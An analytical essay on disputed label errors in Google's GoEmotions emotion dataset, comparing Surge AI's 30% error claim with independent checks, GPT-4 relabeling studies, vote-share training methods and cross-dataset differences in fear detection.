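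The Next Web also accepted the 30% figure without testing it, but disagreed with Chen that better raters with more context could label the comments properly. It argued that nobody knows enough about every part of human life to do so, and that the raters "were given an impossible task". It wanted Google to throw the research "in the trash". It also objected to training AI on people's comments without their consent, and to using any model in decisions about people unless someone had verified that its training data contained no errors.

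One of The Next Web's arguments applies to any classifier. If software picks out résumés with "positive sentiment", a recruiter can check the ones it selects but will never see the ones it wrongly passes over. Hugging Face's page for GoEmotions has a similar warning about emotion detection in hiring and insurance pricing. But The Next Web did not name anyone who used GoEmotions for such decisions, and hardly any large dataset would meet its standard of zero errors. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller found that an average of 3.4% of examples in 10 widely used datasets were mislabeled, according to *Labeling Errors Everywhere*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Surge AI's figure is about nine times as high, although several of those datasets have easier labeling tasks, such as identifying the digit in an image.

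"Impossible" is also too strong. Google's raters agreed well on gratitude and amusement, which people often express in so many words.

The Next Web's article includes no comment from Google, and no public reply from the company or the GoEmotions researchers is known. Hugging Face's page repeats a disclaimer about bias that the researchers published in 2020, before Surge AI's post.

### Subjectivity and Chen's answer

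The main objection to the 30% figure is that people can reasonably disagree about emotions, so a label that one person rejects may not be an error. Chen, who posts on Hacker News as echen, addressed this in a comment evidently from the July discussion. He complained that many engineers who notice bad labels tell themselves that "emotions are subjective" and that the labels are probably fine overall, without realizing how many errors there are or that they could fix them. He argued that more detailed instructions would not help, because raters already know what joy and anger are. He blamed the systems companies use to manage labeling, and said this was why Surge AI existed.

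Chen is right that subjectivity can't justify every label, but he doesn't address the main objection, because he doesn't say how many of the 308 rejected labels were errors and how many were differences of opinion.

Another of his comments shows how hard it can be to tell what a writer meant. The first example in his post is "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO", which Google labeled anger. On Hacker News he considered a version ending in "YOU DINGBAT" and asked whether someone who meant it as an insult would stretch out the word "go". He thought not, but conceded it was "a bit hard to say without that context". His intuition is sensible and most readers would probably share it, but it is based on what people usually mean by such a phrase, and the Reddit user who wrote it could be an exception.

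Elsewhere on the site, Chen explained why raters should see context even if the classifier will not. He wrote that a program may find patterns in the text that point to the right answer but that a person reading the same text alone would miss. He added that he would love to measure the importance of context more rigorously.

### Labels that a model doubts

Vincent Warmerdam looked for errors in GoEmotions ten months before Surge AI published its post. In *Bad Labels* (2021), on his blog koaning, he picked a few emotions at random and, for each one, trained a simple model to predict whether a comment had that label. A simple model can learn that "thank" usually goes with gratitude, but it can't memorize thousands of individual comments, so a few wrong labels barely affect it. Warmerdam took the comments where the model's prediction differed from the label, sorted them so that the labels with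 the lowest predicted probability came first, and read the top 20 for each emotion.

He found that "Thanks. Nice input as always." and "This made my hump day. Thank you good sir" lacked the gratitude label, and that a comment beginning "love love love this" lacked the love label. He also found labels that were wrongly applied, such as curiosity for "She probably has a kid by now." and love for "Weird game lol".

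Many of these are failures to apply an obvious label, a kind of error Surge AI did not ask about. But Warmerdam gave no error rate and wrote that he had not gone through the whole dataset. The 20 most suspicious cases in almost any large dataset would look bad.

In *Google Emotions*, a later worked example for doubtlab, his software for finding doubtful labels, he noted that the data included an identifier for each rater and a mark for very unclear comments, and that the raters had disagreed about some of the examples he found. Only the raw release has those columns, which suggests he used it rather than the filtered release. "Happy Easter everyone!!" also appears three times in one of his lists of ten, probably because three raters had judged it separately. A "thank you" without the gratitude label may therefore be one rater's mistake, and its label in the filtered release is correct if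 the other two raters chose gratitude.

The later example used two models, one based on word counts and the other on numerical representations of meaning. It prioritized comments that were suspect for several reasons, such as disagreement between the models or low confidence in the existing label. It still produced false alarms. One list of comments supposedly missing the label "excitement" included two that the raters had been right to leave without it. In one, a card player called a game "fun but not very exciting". In the other, someone complained about missing replays of penalty calls and ended by repeating "cool" eight times.

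Warmerdam concluded that bad labels were easy to find in GoEmotions, but that he could not expect a "pure label" to exist for emotion. He praised Google's researchers for publishing the information that showed where raters disagreed.

Anote's *Identifying Mislabeled Emotions*, a page advertising a tool for finding labeling errors, attributes a check of 1,000 comments to an Amazon employee called Kenneth. The check's result, 308 errors, is the same as Surge AI's, so the account is almost certainly a retelling of Surge AI's check and not independent evidence.

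### Labels that people like less than GPT-4's

The independent test most similar to Surge AI's came two years later. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues compared the original labels in three emotion datasets with labels from GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. They drew 500 comments from the test portion of GoEmotions, giving rare emotions a better chance of selection. They removed 14 that GPT-4 refused to label and those where both sets of labels were identical, which left 438.

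The evaluators were 59 native speakers of American English in the United States, and up to three of them judged each text. They saw the human labels and GPT-4's labels in random order, without knowing which were which. They rated how accurately each set reflected the writer's emotion, from 1 to 7, and chose the set they agreed with more. On GoEmotions, they chose GPT-4's labels 66.4% of the time.

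Evaluators had to choose one set of labels even if they found both acceptable or both poor, and the researchers had already removed every comment on which GPT-4 fully agreed with the raters. The result therefore does not mean that 66.4% of the original labels were wrong.

The accuracy ratings are more useful for judging Chen's claim. Evaluators rated the original GoEmotions labels 3 or lower 25.2% of the time, compared with about 14% for GPT-4's labels. The two sets of labels were identical for 48 of the 486 usable comments, and evaluators would probably have accepted most of those, so the rate for the whole sample would be about 0.252 × 438/486, or 23%. Counting only ratings of 1 and 2 as errors would reduce it to about 15%.

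These percentages are rough. The sample overrepresented rare emotions, and the evaluators saw no context and may have judged the original labels more harshly because they saw GPT-4's beside them. But the evaluators were Americans judging labels from the filtered release, and they did not work for a company with an interest in the result. Their ratings suggest that a substantial minority of the labels are poor, though probably fewer than 30% are "severely mislabeled".

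The study also supports the subjectivity objection. Across the three datasets, evaluators often disagreed about which labels were better, even when they were confident they could describe the emotion. Two confident evaluators of the same text preferred the same labels 59.2% of the time. Since 62% of all choices favored GPT-4's labels, two people choosing at random in those proportions would have agreed about 53% of the time.

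Niu and colleagues then had another group of Americans label the GoEmotions comments from scratch, choosing from 30 emotions. They measured the overlap between two people's choices by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number of different labels either chose. The overlap averaged only .20. With a list of 11 emotions it rose to .29, but people felt restricted by the options on a third of the comments. Hiring Americans is evidently not enough to produce agreement, at least when they see only the text.

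The researchers also used GPT-4 to filter the training data, keeping a comment only if GPT-4 and the original raters chose at least one of the same labels. Only 16,592 of 42,287 comments passed. The other 61% can't all be mislabeled, because even where the two sets of labels differed, evaluators gave the original ones a 5 or higher about 60% of the time. On test comments that had passed the same filter, a BERT classifier trained on the smaller set scored an F1 of .620, compared with .578 for one trained on everything. On the full test set, with the original labels, the classifier trained on the smaller set did worse, scoring .442 compared with .472. The filter may have removed bad labels, but it also favored comments that were easy for both GPT-4 and BERT to classify.

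### Raters who differ from the consensus

Kucharski's finding that Google's 2020 model matched the consensus labels better than 87% of the raters did may look like evidence against the raters.

The scoring method explains much of this. A rater who chose admiration for the comment about waiting since September is marked as having one false label (admiration) and one missed label (approval), although admiration is a defensible reading. The model had learned from more than 43,000 comments which labels a second rater usually chooses too. If raters tend to misread a joke in the same way, a model that copies their mistake scores higher than the one rater who understood the joke.

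Kucharski compared this with the crowd at a livestock show in Francis Galton's 1907 report, whose guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the actual weight. That crowd's estimate could be checked on a scale, but there is no comparable way to check what a stranger on Reddit felt. Two of Kucharski's readers also gave answers that the consensus could not have included. One would have called the writer of the September comment "impatient but placated", and another felt two parts annoyance to one part relief.

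The comparison shows that a rater's low score against the consensus is poor evidence of careless work, but it neither supports nor refutes the 30% figure.

### Revising labels and retraining

If bad labels do serious harm, correcting them should improve a classifier. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* includes a small test of this, in which the researchers revised the labels of 31 suspicious GoEmotions training comments with the help of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and then trained a new classifier.

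The new classifier's average F1 score was only 0.0023 higher. A much larger gain was unlikely, since the revision affected only 0.07% of the training data and did not change the test labels. The researchers cautioned that the result did not show that the original labels were right. If Chen is right, about 13,000 training comments have bad labels, and no one has published the effect of correcting close to that many.

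### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think the mistake is reducing several judgments to one answer. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), Ohman and Koufakou instead train classifiers on the share of annotators who chose each emotion.

The writer of one comment in Hugging Face's *go emotions raw* quotes the slogan "If you don't wear BROWN AND ORANGE...YOU DON'T MATTER!" and wants it on a T-shirt. Five raters cast seven votes: two for Neutral, two for annoyance, and one each for anger, optimism and approval. Google's rule labels the comment both annoyance and Neutral, which is an odd combination. Vote shares would instead give those two labels 2/7 each and the other three 1/7 each, so a developer could see that the raters disagreed. Vote shares can also preserve a correct reading that only a minority of raters chose, but they can't recover one here,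 because the writer sounds amused or excited and no rater chose either emotion.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, applied the idea to a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They trained it to state a probability for each label and rewarded it according to the formula

*r* = *H*(1 − *D*).

*D* is the distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' vote shares. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. *H* measures how divided the raters were. It is 0 if they all chose the same label and 1 if their votes were spread evenly over all the options. The reward is therefore zero when the raters were unanimous, so the model learns only from comments they disagreed on.

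On GoEmotions, the average distance fell to .465, from .542 for a model trained to favor the majority label. The two models predicted the majority label about equally well, with accuracies of .600 and .595. Leaving *H* out of the formula reduced the distance further, to .449, so the extra weight on contested comments did not help by that measure. Wu and colleagues state that the emotion datasets they used have 5 to 12 judgments per sample, but most GoEmotions comments have three. If three people choose one label each, a label's share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, which gives a crude picture of public opinion.

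Treating disagreement as information would excuse some of the labels that Surge AI listed. "My man!" can be warm praise or a routine greeting, so Neutral is a defensible vote, as it is for the Kamala Harris slogan. "Daaaaaamn girl!", which Google labeled anger, is usually admiring, but an annoyed writer could conceivably type it.

The approval label is much harder to excuse for "Yeah, because not paying a bill on time is equal to murdering children", since the writer is plainly rejecting the comparison. Anger is not a reasonable label for a comment in which someone "aggressively tells friend I love them", because the aggression is a joke about affection. Labeling the insult to two children as approval is just as indefensible.

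Ordinary disagreement also tends to be between similar emotions. Alon and Ko wrote in Google's 2021 post that raters who differed usually chose related labels, such as excitement and joy. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the original raters seldom confused a positive emotion with a negative one. But 14 of Chen's 19 examples have a positive label on a negative comment or the reverse, going by the readings he gives or implies. Most of these are mistakes rather than differences of opinion.

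### Later use of the dataset

Researchers have continued to use GoEmotions, often for its size and its long list of emotions. Niu and colleagues called it "a rich resource for fine-grained emotion classification" in the same paper that found evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels. Wu and colleagues wrote that it contains "intentionally ambiguous samples", though Google's team had filtered the comments to balance the emotions, not to find ambiguous cases.

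*Fear Is Not Always Fear* raises a problem that better raters would not solve. The researchers trained one model on GoEmotions and two other datasets, with a separate output for each, and ran it on 2,765 social media texts. The output trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on BRIGHTER, a newer dataset, marked 70.8%. The two outputs ranked the texts by fearfulness in nearly the same order (correlation .897). They differed mainly in their threshold for marking a text as fearful, largely because fear is much rarer among the GoEmotions labels. Estimates of how much fear people express online could therefore differ ninefold depending on which output is used, even if every label in both datasets were defensible.
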